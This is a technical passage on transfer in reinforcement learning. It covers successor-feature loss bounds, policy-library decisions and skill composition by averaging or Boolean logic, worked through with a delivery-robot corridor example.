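Barreto and colleagues at first proved a limit only for requests in the span of the features. Their 2018 paper extended it to any request, as long as the environment's dynamics stay the same. Write r for the requested reward, φ·w for the fitted one and rⱼ for the reward that library policy j is optimal for. If GPI chooses the actions, then

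loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (‖r − φ·w‖∞ + minⱼ ‖φ·w − rⱼ‖∞ + ε)

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute difference in any state and for any action. The brackets contain a misfit, a distance and an estimation error. The misfit is the largest projection residual, so it is zero for a request in the span. The distance runs from the fitted reward to the nearest task that the library has solved. The estimation error ε is the most by which the library's value estimates can be wrong.

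The proof uses the fact that if two rewards never differ by more than δ in one step, switching from one to the other changes any policy's value by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which is δ/(1 − γ). The best achievable value can't change by more than that either.

Suppose the misfit is δ. Switching from the requested reward to the fitted one lowers the best achievable value by at most δ/(1 − γ). Switching back lowers the composite policy's value by at most the same amount, so the misfit adds 2δ/(1 − γ) to the bound on that policy's loss. The rest of the bound covers the composite policy's loss under the fitted reward. GPI makes this policy at least as good as the stored policy for the nearest solved task, apart from a loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ) due to errors in the values. That stored policy is optimal for a slightly different reward, so comparing it with the best policy for the fitted reward means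 switching between rewards and back again, which adds 2/(1 − γ) times the distance between the two rewards.

In the corridor example, suppose the carpet's penalty c is at most 1, so every reward lies between −1 and 0. Suppose also that the robot uses a perfectly trained behavioural foundation model. It has an optimal policy for the fitted reward itself and its value estimates are exact, so only the misfit of 0.5 remains. For a single trip, where γ is 0, the limit on the loss is 1. The robot can actually lose at most 0.5, and it loses 0.3 when c is 0.3 or 0.7. (Strictly, the theorem compares policies after the same first action, but with exact values the proof also covers the choice of that action.)

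If the trips continue indefinitely and γ is 0.9, the limit rises to 10. Every policy's value lies between −10 and 0, so no loss could exceed 10 anyway. With c at 0.7 and trips alternating between day and night, the real loss is at most about 1.6. The limit is so loose because it covers the worst case, in which the misfit is as large as possible at every step and always counts against the robot.

When the distance and the estimation error are zero, the limit is the largest residual multiplied by a constant, which is also the worst-case bound from the theorem by Tu and colleagues. The limit therefore gives no more warning than the residual does. For a single trip with c at 1.2, the limit is 1 even though the user loses nothing.

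The limit is useful only when all three quantities are small. To guarantee a loss below 5% of the range of possible values, the three must add up to less than 2.5% of the range of rewards, which is 0.025 in the corridor. The estimation error is especially hard to keep this small because it is an error in values, which are sums over many steps. With γ at 0.9, an error of 0.25 in values that range from −10 to 0 adds 5 to the limit.

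Large weights make this worse. *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (2023) notes that a long task vector amplifies the effect of errors in the successor features. The nearly identical features in the earlier example had weights of about 9.7 and −10.3. An error of 0.01 in each successor feature could change a value by 0.2, which adds 4 to the limit when γ is 0.9. With the ordinary weights of −0.5 and −0.7, the same errors would add only 0.24.

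The designer can sometimes lower the limit by fitting the weight differently. If one recorded trip in ten is at night, least squares gives the tiles a weight of −0.1, and the largest residual is 0.9. Minimising the largest residual instead would give a weight of −0.5 again and reduce the limit for a single trip from 1.8 to 1.

Barreto and colleagues infer from their result that performance should degrade gracefully as requests move away from the span. But performance can also be poor on a request within the span if the library has solved no similar task. They tested GPI over the stored policies in a simulated 3D room that the agent saw through a camera, using features that could express the test tasks. When all the rewards were positive, GPI did about as well as an agent that also learned a policy for the task. On tasks with negative rewards, the agent that kept learning eventually did better.

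### Bracketing the best possible value

In *Policy Caches with Successor Features*, Nemecek and Parr (2021) ask when an agent should learn a new policy instead of reusing its old ones. Their method calculates lower and upper bounds on the value of the best policy for a new task vector.

Suppose the robot also delivers letters and collects cups, and its two features count these jobs. The library holds a letter policy and a cup policy. The letter policy is optimal for the task vector (1, 0), which rewards only letters. Its discounted totals from the usual starting point are 10 letters and 2 cups. The cup policy is optimal for (0, 1), and its totals are 1 letter and 8 cups.

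A user now wants both jobs weighted equally, so the task vector is (0.5, 0.5). On this task, the letter policy is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and the cup policy is worth 4.5, so the best policy is worth at least 6. The letter policy already delivers the most letters possible, 10, and no policy can collect more than 8 cups, so the best policy is worth at most 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. The gap between the bounds is 3, or 50% of the lower bound.

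The same reasoning works for any task vector w that is a sum of solved task vectors, w = Σ αᵢwᵢ, with no negative αᵢ. Write Vᵢ(w) for the value of policy i on task w, and V*(w) for the best possible value. Then

maxᵢ Vᵢ(w) ≤ V*(w) ≤ Σ αᵢVᵢ(wᵢ)

The upper bound holds because the best policy for the new task can't outperform any solved task's own optimal policy on that solved task. The best policy's value on the new task is the sum of its values on the solved tasks, weighted by the αᵢ.

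In a larger library, several sets of αᵢ may produce the same task vector, and some give tighter bounds than others. Nemecek and Parr find the lowest upper bound with a linear program, a standard method for optimising a linear objective under linear constraints. Suppose the robot trains on (0.5, 0.5) and the best policy delivers 7 letters and collects 7 cups, so it is worth 7. The next user asks for (0.6, 0.4). Using only the first two tasks, the upper bound is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. The linear program instead combines 0.2 of the letter task with 0.8 of the (0.5, 0.5) task, which lowers the bound to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.6. The policy trained on (0.5, 0.5) is worth 7 on the user's task, so the gap is only 9%.

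The decision rule is to learn a new policy if the gap, divided by the absolute value of the lower bound, exceeds a threshold η. With η = 0.1, the robot would train for (0.5, 0.5) but not for (0.6, 0.4). Whether avoiding a possible 50% loss justifies training depends on the alternatives, such as asking the user.

These bounds are much tighter than the limit based on rewards alone. With γ at 0.9 and at most one job of each kind per step, that limit allows a loss of 10 on (0.5, 0.5), even with exact values, while the new bounds allow 3. They avoid the factor 1/(1 − γ) because the values of the solved tasks already reflect what the robot can do in the building.

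A drawback of the ratio in the decision rule is that it depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If every task gave 1 extra point per step, all the values would rise by 10 when γ is 0.9. The bounds on (0.5, 0.5) would become 16 and 19, and the gap would shrink from 50% to 19%, although the user could still lose 3 points. A designer who knows how many points matter to the user could set the threshold in points instead.

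### Requests with negative weights

Suppose the next user wants cups collected but dislikes letter deliveries, so the task vector is (−1, 1). No sum of the solved tasks with non-negative αᵢ gives letters a weight of −1, so the linear program has no solution and provides no upper bound. The cup policy still gives a lower bound of 7, from its 8 cups minus its 1 letter. The lack of a solution is a useful warning that the library has no training for requests in this direction.

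*Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2022) extends the bounds to negative weights. Limiting how much a policy can gain by avoiding letters requires knowing the fewest letters it could deliver. If the number of letters delivered can't be negative, letters add at most 0 to the policy's value, when it delivers none. The cups are worth at most 8, so the best policy is worth between 7 and 8, a gap of 14%.

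For a solved task with a negative αᵢ, Kim and colleagues replace the best value with the worst possible value, or with something lower. A simple choice is the lowest single-step reward divided by 1 − γ, but this can be very pessimistic. If the robot could lose a letter at every step, the worst letter total would be −10 with γ at 0.9, and the upper bound would rise from 8 to 18. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that very low minimum rewards weaken their method, and suggest learning the worst achievable value in each state instead.

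### How well the bounds work in simulations

Nemecek and Parr tested their rule in three simulated environments. In Gridworld, the agent collects objects on the way to a goal. In Terrainworld, it crosses a grid with different types of terrain. In Reacher, a robot arm with two joints touches targets. The library started with one policy per basic task, such as touching one particular target, and later tasks combined the basic ones.

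| Environment | Basic tasks | Later tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 12 | 1,573 | With η = 0.1, the agent avoided about two thirds of new policies |
| Terrainworld | 7 | 128 | With η = 0.01, the library was about a third smaller |
| Reacher | 12 | 286 | The stored policies did well at every threshold, but the upper bound was loose |

The results are averages over 10,000 random task orders in Gridworld and 5,000 in each of the others. Nemecek and Parr trained all the policies beforehand, then simulated which ones the agent would have learned at each threshold. The savings therefore come from simulation, though training on demand should give the same library.

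In Gridworld, they also compared their new upper bound with the earlier one by Barreto and colleagues. The difference between the two upper bounds was far larger than the gap between the new upper and lower bounds.

The Reacher results show why a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds is weak evidence that a better policy exists. The best of the basic policies was already close to optimal on the new tasks, so raising the threshold hardly lowered the guaranteed value. But the upper bound became much looser when the library held fewer policies. An agent with a low threshold would have trained many policies for little benefit, because the bounds didn't show that the true best value was close to the lower bound.

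A narrow gap is more informative. If the values are accurate, it proves that no policy can do much better on the task vector.

### Using the bounds to correct value estimates

Kim and colleagues use the bounds for a different purpose. They study a single network that takes a task vector as input and estimates the successor features of its policy, much as a behavioural foundation model does. The estimates may be poor for task vectors unlike those in training. For example, a network trained only to approach goals may give very wrong values when the user wants the agent to avoid them.

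Constrained GPI requires no further training and forces each value estimate to lie between the bounds before the agent picks an action. If the network's estimate for an action is 12 but the bounds are 7 and 8, the agent uses 8. If the estimate is 5, the agent uses 7.

The Scavenger experiments compared constrained GPI with ordinary GPI on an 11 × 11 grid with 20 objects from either two or four classes. Each training task rewarded one class. The test tasks gave every class a weight of either 1 or −1, so nearly all had at least one negative weight. Constrained GPI scored clearly higher than ordinary GPI with the same networks. The table shows how often the bounds made a difference.

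| Classes of object | Highest values raised to the lower bound | Highest values cut to the upper bound | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 24% | 43% | 22% |
| Four | 6% | 47% | 21% |

These corrections could also serve as a warning. If the bounds are accurate, any estimate outside them must be wrong, so frequent corrections suggest that the network is unreliable for this request. An absence of corrections is weaker evidence that the network is reliable, because a wrong estimate can still lie within the bounds.

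Kim and colleagues also report gains on a version of Reacher and in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment where the agent had to reach a goal using camera images and the goal's coordinates. In one test, the goals were in the left half of the room during training and in the right half afterwards. In the other, the agent trained on nearby goals and then had to reach distant ones. Constrained GPI did better than ordinary GPI in both tests, but all the methods did much worse with distant goals, so correcting the values evidently can't replace missing training.

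### Errors that the decision rule ignores

Nemecek and Parr's theorem allows for estimation error by lowering the lower bound and raising the upper one, but their decision rule does not. They acknowledge assuming low error in their experiments. The error was practically zero in Gridworld because the agent could store an exact value for every state.

The omission can reverse a decision. On the task (0.6, 0.4), the bounds were 7 and 7.6, a small enough gap to reuse the stored policy when η is 0.1. If each stored value could be wrong by 0.5, the bounds would be 6.5 and 8.1. The gap would then be 25%, so the robot should train. Nemecek and Parr suggest estimating the error by running each policy on its own task after learning it and comparing the feature totals with the library's estimates.

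Such a check wouldn't reveal that a policy is suboptimal for its own task. Suppose training stopped early and the letter policy delivers only 7 letters, although 10 are possible. If the library has recorded 7 correctly, the check finds no error. For a user who asks only for letters, the lower and upper bounds are then both 7, so the gap is zero even though a better policy exists. The upper bound is valid only if the stored policies are optimal, or if someone knows how far from optimal they could be.

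### A narrow gap for the wrong reward

The discussion so far has assumed that the task vector represents exactly what the user wants. Nemecek and Parr assume this too, as do Kim and colleagues, and their bounds have no term for the projection residual. The bounds can therefore show that a policy is nearly optimal for φ·w, but φ·w may not be the reward the user requested.

In the corridor example, with the carpet at 0.7, the fitted task vector is (−0.5, −0.7). A perfectly trained behavioural foundation model has the best policy for that vector, which takes the tiles every time. On a single trip, both bounds are −0.5, so the gap is zero and indicates no problem, even though the robot makes noise every night.

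The bounds can also trigger a warning for a reason unrelated to the user's problem. Suppose the library has only two solved tasks, (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The best policy for the first always takes the carpet, the best policy for the second always takes the tiles, and each is worth 0 on its own task. On the fitted vector, the lower bound is −0.5 and the upper bound is 0, a gap of 100%. Under the rule, the robot would therefore train on the fitted reward. Training would produce "always tiles" again, which would close the gap but make the nights no quieter.

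A designer could widen the bounds to allow for the misfit, using the same step as in the proof by Barreto and colleagues. If the largest residual is δ, the designer subtracts δ/(1 − γ) from the lower bound and adds it to the upper one. With γ at 0.9, both bounds on the fitted vector are −5. A largest residual of 0.5 moves them to −10 and 0, a range that again covers every possible value.

Treating the residual as a separate task would give a tighter upper bound. The best value for the request is at most the best value for the fitted reward plus the best value for the residual. On a single night trip, the residual is −0.5 for the tiles and 0 for the carpet, so its best value is 0 and the upper bound is −0.5. The robot's choice is actually worth −1, so comparing it with the bound would detect the problem. But in longer tasks, finding the best value for the residual could take as much training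 as the request itself.

### Libraries that are optimal for every task vector

Better training doesn't remove the blind spot. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) proves that if a library contains a convex coverage set, GPI finds an optimal policy for every task vector whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Rescaling extends the result to any other positive total, but not to negative weights. To cover a user who dislikes letters, the designer would have to add a feature that counts letters negatively.

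Their method builds the library by training a new policy on the task where the library could lose the most. With only the letter and cup policies, that task is the vector (0.4, 0.6), where both policies are worth 5.2. If the agent just picks its best stored policy, a theorem from 1988 guarantees that the library's largest loss occurs at a crossover point like this one. There may be many such points, so the method starts with the one where the upper bound is furthest above the library's value. Here the upper bound is 8.8, so the loss could be as much as 3.6.

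Alegre and colleagues calculate their upper bound by finding the best feature totals that don't contradict the results on solved tasks. For the robot, the best policy consistent with those results would deliver 10 letters and collect 8 cups. They prove that this method gives the same upper bound as Nemecek and Parr's linear program. The program failed for (−1, 1) because the solved tasks don't limit how far below zero the letter total could go.

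In tests, a few well-chosen policies were often sufficient. In a simple treasure-hunting game, GPI over three policies reproduced the behaviour of the whole coverage set. With a simulated robot arm, the library reached its final performance after five rounds of training, and competing methods hadn't matched it after another 15 rounds.

The robot in the corridor already has such a library. For any pair of weights, the best policy is either "always tiles" or "always carpet", and the robot has both. GPI makes the optimal choice for every task vector, so training on more task vectors could not improve it. But none of those vectors represents a user who minds the tiles only at night.

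### Do newer results help?

*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends these guarantees to new tasks in which the dynamics differ as well as the reward, such as a floor with less grip. Its bound adds terms for the difference in dynamics. When the dynamics are the same, those terms vanish and leave the original bound by Barreto and colleagues, so the result is broader but not tighter. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) extends the guarantees to games in which two players take turns. Both results require that the features can express the reward exactly.

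*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) gives the exact loss caused by wrong value estimates, rather than an upper limit, in the special case where the agent is penalized for departing from a reference policy. This loss equals a measure of the error in the advantages. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average choice. An error that raises the value of every action equally therefore causes no loss, although it would be counted in full in the older limit's ε. But calculating the exact loss requires the true advantages, which a system doesn't have for a new request.

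The same paper mentions attempts to represent rewards outside the span by letting finer features depend on the coarser description of the task, so the reward is no longer a fixed weighted sum. Such a model could represent more requests, but the upper bounds of Nemecek and Parr and of Kim and colleagues wouldn't carry over directly, because they add up values from solved tasks in the same proportions as the task vectors.

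## What warnings are available when skills are combined by averaging or by logic?

The checks described so far need features and a task vector, but some skill libraries have neither. They store a separate value function for each skill, and the agent combines these functions directly. It can average them when the user wants two things at once, or apply logical rules such as "either of these" and "not that". Combining skills this way doesn't involve fitting a reward, so there is no projection residual to inspect. The stored skills still provide some evidence of whether they can be combined.

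### Averaging two skills

Most research on averaging uses entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a bonus at each step equal to α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The best policy then picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). When α is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the best action.

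Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, train one policy per objective in this way. For a task whose reward is ½(r₁ + r₂), they estimate the action-values as

Q_avg = ½(Q₁ + Q₂)

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the best achievable values on the two original tasks.

This estimate is never too low, but it can be far too high. It is Nemecek and Parr's upper bound for two equally weighted tasks, which a policy reaches only if it does as well as possible on both at once. Here the agent acts as if the bound were the true value.

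Suppose a wall separates the entrances to the robot's two corridors. One skill, for wet loads, scores 1 for the tiles and −5 for the carpet. The other, for quiet deliveries, scores the reverse. Both lose 1 for hitting the wall. In the hall, the robot can wait, for a reward of 0, or roll forward. Once it rolls forward, it is moving too fast to stop and has to turn left, turn right or hit the wall. A user asks the robot to deliver a wet mop at night.

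Rolling forward is worth 1 under each skill, because that skill's own policy would then turn into the correct corridor. The average is also 1, so the robot rolls forward. At the entrances, each corridor averages ½(1 − 5) = −2 and the wall averages −1, so the robot steers into the wall. Rolling forward was therefore worth −1, not 1, and the robot should have waited.

### Correcting the average

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, prove that subtracting a correction C makes the average exact. For two equally weighted skills with policies π₁ and π₂,

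C(s, a) = −αγ E[ log Σ √(π₁(a′|s′) π₂(a′|s′)) · exp(−C(s′, a′)/α) ]

where s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. The square roots measure how much the two policies overlap. If the policies are identical from then on, the sum is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the average needs no correction. As the overlap shrinks, the sum approaches 0 and the correction grows. The exponential carries back corrections from later steps and gives less weight to actions that lead to large disagreements.

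For the robot, with α = 0.5 and no discounting, each skill picks its own corridor at the entrances 98% of the time and the wall in nearly all other cases. The overlap is only 0.023, which gives a correction of 1.89. This lowers the value of rolling forward from 1.01 (slightly above 1 because of the entropy bonus) to −0.88, and the probability that the robot rolls forward from 88% to 15%. The probability stays above zero because the entropy bonus rewards varied choices.

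Haarnoja and colleagues had earlier proved a bound. The true value lies between Q_avg and Q_avg − C\*, where C\* also adds up the divergence between the two policies but assumes that the agent always heads for the largest disagreement. On the robot's short trip, this bound equals the exact correction. In longer tasks it can be much looser. Suppose the robot could also take a ramp that suits both skills, and each skill picks the ramp half the time and rolling forward the other half. For the step leading up to that choice, C\* is still 1.89, but the exact correction is only 0.34. (The main text of the paper leaves out a factor of ½ that appears in the proof. The bound holds without it but is twice as loose.)

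A second theorem bounds how much the agent loses by following the averaged policy. The bound adds up C\* over the states this policy visits. For the robot in the hall, the bound is 1.67, while the actual loss is 0.68, counting the entropy bonus. Haarnoja and colleagues say the bound is probably quite loose. It is also infinite for two deterministic policies unless they are identical.

### Compatible and incompatible skills in tests

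Haarnoja and colleagues combined skills that were mostly compatible. In simulation, one skill pushed a cylinder to a chosen x-position and another pushed it to a chosen y-position. The table compares policies trained directly on both coordinates with policies made by averaging, which required no new interaction with the environment. Soft Q-learning can represent several good options at once, whereas NAF, an older method, describes each skill's values with a single peak.

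| Target | Soft Q-learning, trained directly | Soft Q-learning, averaged | NAF, trained directly | NAF, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Bottom right | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

The numbers are average distances from the target. The results varied widely, so small differences mean little, but averaging clearly hurt NAF on the last target. A third method, DDPG, uses deterministic policies, and its averaged policies came reasonably close to all three targets. An infinite bound is therefore not evidence that a combination will fail.

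The researchers also combined two skills on a real robot arm, one for stacking Lego blocks and one for avoiding an obstacle. In ten attempts with each skill alone, the stacking skill hit the obstacle every time and stacked the blocks three times, while the avoidance skill never stacked them. The averaged policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks every time.

Hunt and colleagues looked for cases where averaging fails. They trained a simulated four-legged body, called an ant, to reach either of two squares. The averaged policy ended up between the squares, much as the robot does at the wall. GPI did well because following one of the stored policies was nearly the best option. On a small grid where one skill moved left and the other moved up, averaging worked well, but GPI did not consistently move both left and up.

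Both methods failed on the grid version of a task the researchers call "tricky". In one corner of the grid, each skill earns a reward of 1, but in different places. In the opposite corner, both earn 0.75 in the same place. Standing in one skill's place in the first corner earns only 0.5 on the combined task, so the agent should go to the opposite corner. But each skill alone leads the agent to the first corner, and so does their average. With the corrected values, the agent reached the right place on the grid, as did a simulated arm and, almost always, the ant. GPI also got the ant to the right place almost every time, but it mostly sent the arm to the wrong places, as averaging did.

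### Which warnings can the system compute in time?

Computing the divergence between the two policies in the current state requires only the stored policies. On the tricky tasks, though, this warning may come too late, because the two policies agree for most of the way and diverge only near the corner where their rewards separate.

A check that looks one step ahead comes from *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It covers any rule for combining skills and treats the correction as the value function of a new task, with the reward

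κ = combined reward + γ · (combined value of the next state) − combined value of the action taken

If κ is zero everywhere, the combined values are exact. For rolling forward, κ is −0.88 − 1.01 = −1.89. The system can therefore detect the problem before the robot moves if it can predict the next state. Without a model of the environment, it can compute κ from recorded steps instead.

Finding the full correction from κ means solving another reinforcement-learning problem, which can take as much work as learning the requested task. A worst-case bound is easier to compute. If κ is never below −δ, the combined value is too high by at most δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 1.89 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 18.9, which is far too loose to guide a robot whose rewards lie between −5 and 1.

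GPI can provide a tighter warning. Following either stored policy after rolling forward is worth about −2 on the combined task, so the true value lies between −2 and the average of about 1. For waiting, both limits are 0. Rolling forward is risky because the gap between its limits is wide, although its true value could still have been close to 1. Hunt and colleagues extend the GPI guarantee to entropy-regularised policies, but computing the lower limit requires each policy's value under the other skill's reward. This information is available in a library with successor features but not in one that stores only Q₁ and Q₂.

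The system can also learn C before any request arrives. Hunt and colleagues used the experience gathered while training the skills to train one correction network per pair, with the relative weight of the two skills as an input. A library of 10 skills needs 45 such networks, and estimating the correction for three or more skills at once is considerably harder. A simpler version learns C only for equal weights and multiplies it by 4b(1 − b) when one skill has weight b. It did almost as well on the tasks they tried, except the one with a simple moving point, where using the GPI value as a lower limit restored good performance.

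Even with an exact correction, the best policy for the average may not satisfy both skills. Fully satisfying one skill and failing the other earns half the maximum score, and if the penalty for travel is large enough, the best policy for the average may do only that.

### When OR, AND and NOT are exact

Logical composition applies to tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues gave the basic result for OR in *Will it Blend?* (2018), a workshop paper later published as *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They assume that every action has a predictable result and that tasks differ only in the reward at the end.

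Under these assumptions, the reward collected on the way to a given end state is the same for every task. If a user would accept either of two tasks, each end state gets the higher of its two rewards, and the best value is the higher of the two stored values. Taking the maximum is optimal here, whereas in GPI it guarantees only an improvement on the stored policies. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) points out that the same rule has to apply to rewards and values because the value at an end state is the reward.

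Skills are harder to combine with AND than with OR. In a video game, van Niekerk and colleagues averaged the values for collecting blue objects and collecting squares to make an agent that collects the blue square. The agent usually succeeded, but it sometimes behaved poorly near squares of another colour.

Suppose a robot has one skill that accepts shelves A and C and another that accepts B and C. A and B are one step away and C is 12 steps away. A shelf scores 2 under a skill that accepts it and 0 under one that doesn't, and each step subtracts 0.1. Under the averaged reward, A and B are each worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and C is worth 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the robot delivers to a shelf that only one of the skills accepts. Taking the lower of the two skills' ordinary values doesn't solve this, because each skill's values are based on the trip to the nearest shelf it accepts and include no information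 about C.

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem by storing a value for every end state g, written Q(s, g, a), with a large penalty for ending anywhere else. For each g, OR takes the higher of two values and AND takes the lower. NOT is

Q_all(s, g, a) + Q_none(s, g, a) − Q(s, g, a)

where "all" is the task that accepts every end state and "none" is the task that accepts none. The agent then heads for the end state with the highest combined value, which is C in the example.

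These richer values take more experience to learn, but they let an agent solve many tasks by combining a few skills. In a simulated building with four rooms, the agent learned to reach the top rooms and to reach the left rooms. By combining these two skills, it solved the tasks for all 16 possible sets of acceptable rooms.

The same method can express the request that no task vector could represent in the corridor example. The robot's end state now records whether it arrived by day or night and which corridor it used, so there are four end states. With one skill for "used the tiles" and one for "arrived at night", the request is NOT (tiles AND night). The robot takes the shorter, tiled corridor by day and the carpeted one at night. But NOT only makes the robot prefer to avoid the tiles at night; it doesn't forbid them. If an acceptable arrival scores 2, an unacceptable one scores 0 and each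 step subtracts 0.1, the robot still takes the tiles at night when the carpeted route is more than 20 steps longer.

### Requests that break the assumptions

| Assumption | Example that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Each action has a predictable result | A lift that stops at a random floor |
| Tasks share the same states, actions and dynamics | Workers block a corridor |
| Tasks differ only in the reward at the end | "Use as little battery as you can on the way" |
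| The end state shows whether the robot met the request | "Letters first, then cups", with no memory of the order |
| The end state includes any relevant time | "Before nine o'clock", with no clock |
| Each end state is either acceptable or not | "Preferably shelf A, otherwise B" |

The full laws of Boolean logic require the last assumption, but each operator gives exact values without it. The theory also leaves out discounting. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026) keeps all of these restrictions, so they still apply in newer work.

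Even OR can fail when actions have random outcomes. Suppose a lift takes the robot to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability, and a ramp leads only to floor 1, with a penalty of 0.2. Reaching an accepted floor scores 1. The lift is worth 0.5 to each single-floor skill, and the ramp is worth 0.8 to the floor 1 skill, so the ramp has the higher combined value. But if the user accepts either floor, the lift always scores 1.

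Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested how much such violations matter by making the four-room agent slip at random, giving tasks different end states and adding rewards along the way. For most of the 16 tasks, the combined policies were still optimal or very close to it. This is weak evidence about requests that concern the route, because the extra reward was at most about 0.05 per step, compared with 2 at the goal, and the researchers left it out when they scored the policies.

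When rewards along the way differ, ordinary combined values can still serve as bounds. If the intended reward at every step is the higher of two rewards, the higher stored value can't be too high, because following that skill earns at least as much under the new reward. If the intended reward is the lower of the two, the lower stored value can't be too low. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives upper and lower bounds for a wider class of combinations, including skills with arbitrary rewards. It uses them to clip value estimates for new tasks, as constrained GPI does for task vectors. A wide gap between the bounds could trigger a warning but, as with task vectors, would not prove that the combined policy is poor.

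When a request has steps that must happen in order, the agent needs a record of its progress. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (2021) adds a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks which stage of the task the agent has reached. The agent uses combined values to transfer what it knows to each new task, and it learned these tasks more efficiently than agents without transfer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) describes a similar system, the Skill Machine, which uses combined values to initialise its policies.

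### Checking a logical request before acting

With a logical library, the system can detect some mismatches without running a policy, by checking a table of end states. Each row is an end state, and each column records whether a stored skill accepts it. If two end states have identical rows, every formula treats them alike. A library with a "tiles" skill but no "night" skill therefore can't express a ban on tiles only at night, and the table shows which distinction is missing. The check fails if a person or a program has already replaced the request with a formula that only approximates it.

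The table also shows when the agent can compose existing skills and when it must learn a new one. It can compose if a formula separates the acceptable end states from the rest. Otherwise it needs a new skill that makes the missing distinction, such as "arrived at night". According to the survey, later work applies logical composition to lifelong learning, where tasks keep arriving from an unknown distribution, and provides guarantees on how well the agent's skills will generalise.

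A valid formula can still be impossible to satisfy. If the wet mop must stay off the carpet and the night trip must stay off the tiles, no corridor meets both conditions. The conflict doesn't show up in the combined values. Every end state has the same low reward, so the robot heads for the nearest one. Evaluating the formula on each row of the table reveals the conflict before the robot moves.

The stored values allow one more check. Subtracting Q_none from the combined value for an end state cancels the travel cost and leaves only the difference in final reward. With rewards of 2 and 0, the result should be 2 if the end state is acceptable and reachable, and 0 otherwise. A result of 1.3 would mean an assumption is wrong or a value estimate is inaccurate. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect inaccurate neural network estimates to cause far more error than broken assumptions. The subtraction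 can reveal some of these inaccuracies but misses errors that affect both values equally.

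## What does disagreement among value estimates show?

If an agent can compute the same value in two ways, the results should match. Subtracting Q_none from a combined value relies on this, and libraries with successor features allow many more such comparisons. But "disagreement" can refer to four different comparisons, and a large difference is a bad sign in only some of them.

### Four kinds of disagreement

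| What differs | Formula | What the system computes | What a large difference suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The values of different library policies | maxᵢ ψᵢ·w − minᵢ ψᵢ·w | One weighted sum per policy | Nothing wrong; the policies suit different tasks |
| Separately trained estimates of one policy's value | Standard deviation of ψ⁽ᵏ⁾·w over the estimates k | One weighted sum per estimate | Too little data about this policy |
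| An estimate and a known bound | Distance by which ψ·w lies outside the bound | One comparison per bound | An error in the estimate or in the bound |
| The predicted and the observed return | G − ψ·w, where G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | A running total of the rewards | Wrong values, a changed environment, a poor fit or chance |

Different policies should have different values. On the fitted task vector (−0.5, −0.7), "always tiles" has a value of −0.5 and "always carpet" has a value of −0.7, and the library includes both because they differ. A system that treated this difference as a warning sign would issue a warning whenever the library offered a real choice.

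A broken bound is the only one of the four that proves an error. The bounds that are easiest to compute come from the range of the fitted reward. If that reward always lies between −1 and 0 and γ is 0.9, every value lies between −10 and 0, so an estimate of 0.3 must be wrong. The tighter bounds that Kim and colleagues use to clip estimates can also reveal errors, but a violation could also mean that the stored values used to compute the bound are wrong.

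Successor features also have to satisfy an equation. The features to expect from now on must equal the features of this step plus γ times those to expect from the next step. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes how networks learn by shrinking the gap between the two sides,

ψ(s, a) − φ(s) − γψ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the policy takes in the next state s′. A system can compute the same gap when a request arrives and multiply it by w, since only the weighted sum ψ·w affects the choice of action. For a policy that takes the tiles now and again one step later, the correct entry in ψ is 1.9. If the network's output is 2.3 now and 1 at the next step, the gap is 2.3 − 1 − 0.9 = 0.4. With a tile weight of −0.5, the value is off by −0.2.

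If actions have random results, only the average gap has to be zero. A small gap is also weak evidence that the values are accurate. In a task that runs indefinitely with γ = 0.9, values that are all too high by 1 leave a gap of only 0.1 at each step.

The difference between predicted and observed return splits into two parts:

G − ψ·w = (Σ γᵗφₜ − ψ)·w + Σ γᵗeₜ

The first part compares the features the agent encountered with the ones it predicted. The second adds up the projection residual along the way. On a night trip over the tiles, the prediction is −0.5 and the result is −1. The robot encountered the features it predicted, so the whole difference comes from the residual. By day, the difference is +0.5. If half the trips are at night, the differences average to zero, and a system that tracks only the average detects no error. A system also detects no error if it scores the trips with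 the fitted reward instead of the user's.

### Ensembles of successor features

To measure the second kind of disagreement, a designer trains several copies of the successor-feature network for the same policy. The copies start from different random weights and often learn from different random subsets of the data. Where the data determine the answer, the copies converge. Where data are missing, nothing forces them to agree. For K copies with average ψ̄, the spread on a new request is the square root of

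σ² = (1/K) Σₖ ((ψ⁽ᵏ⁾ − ψ̄)·w)²

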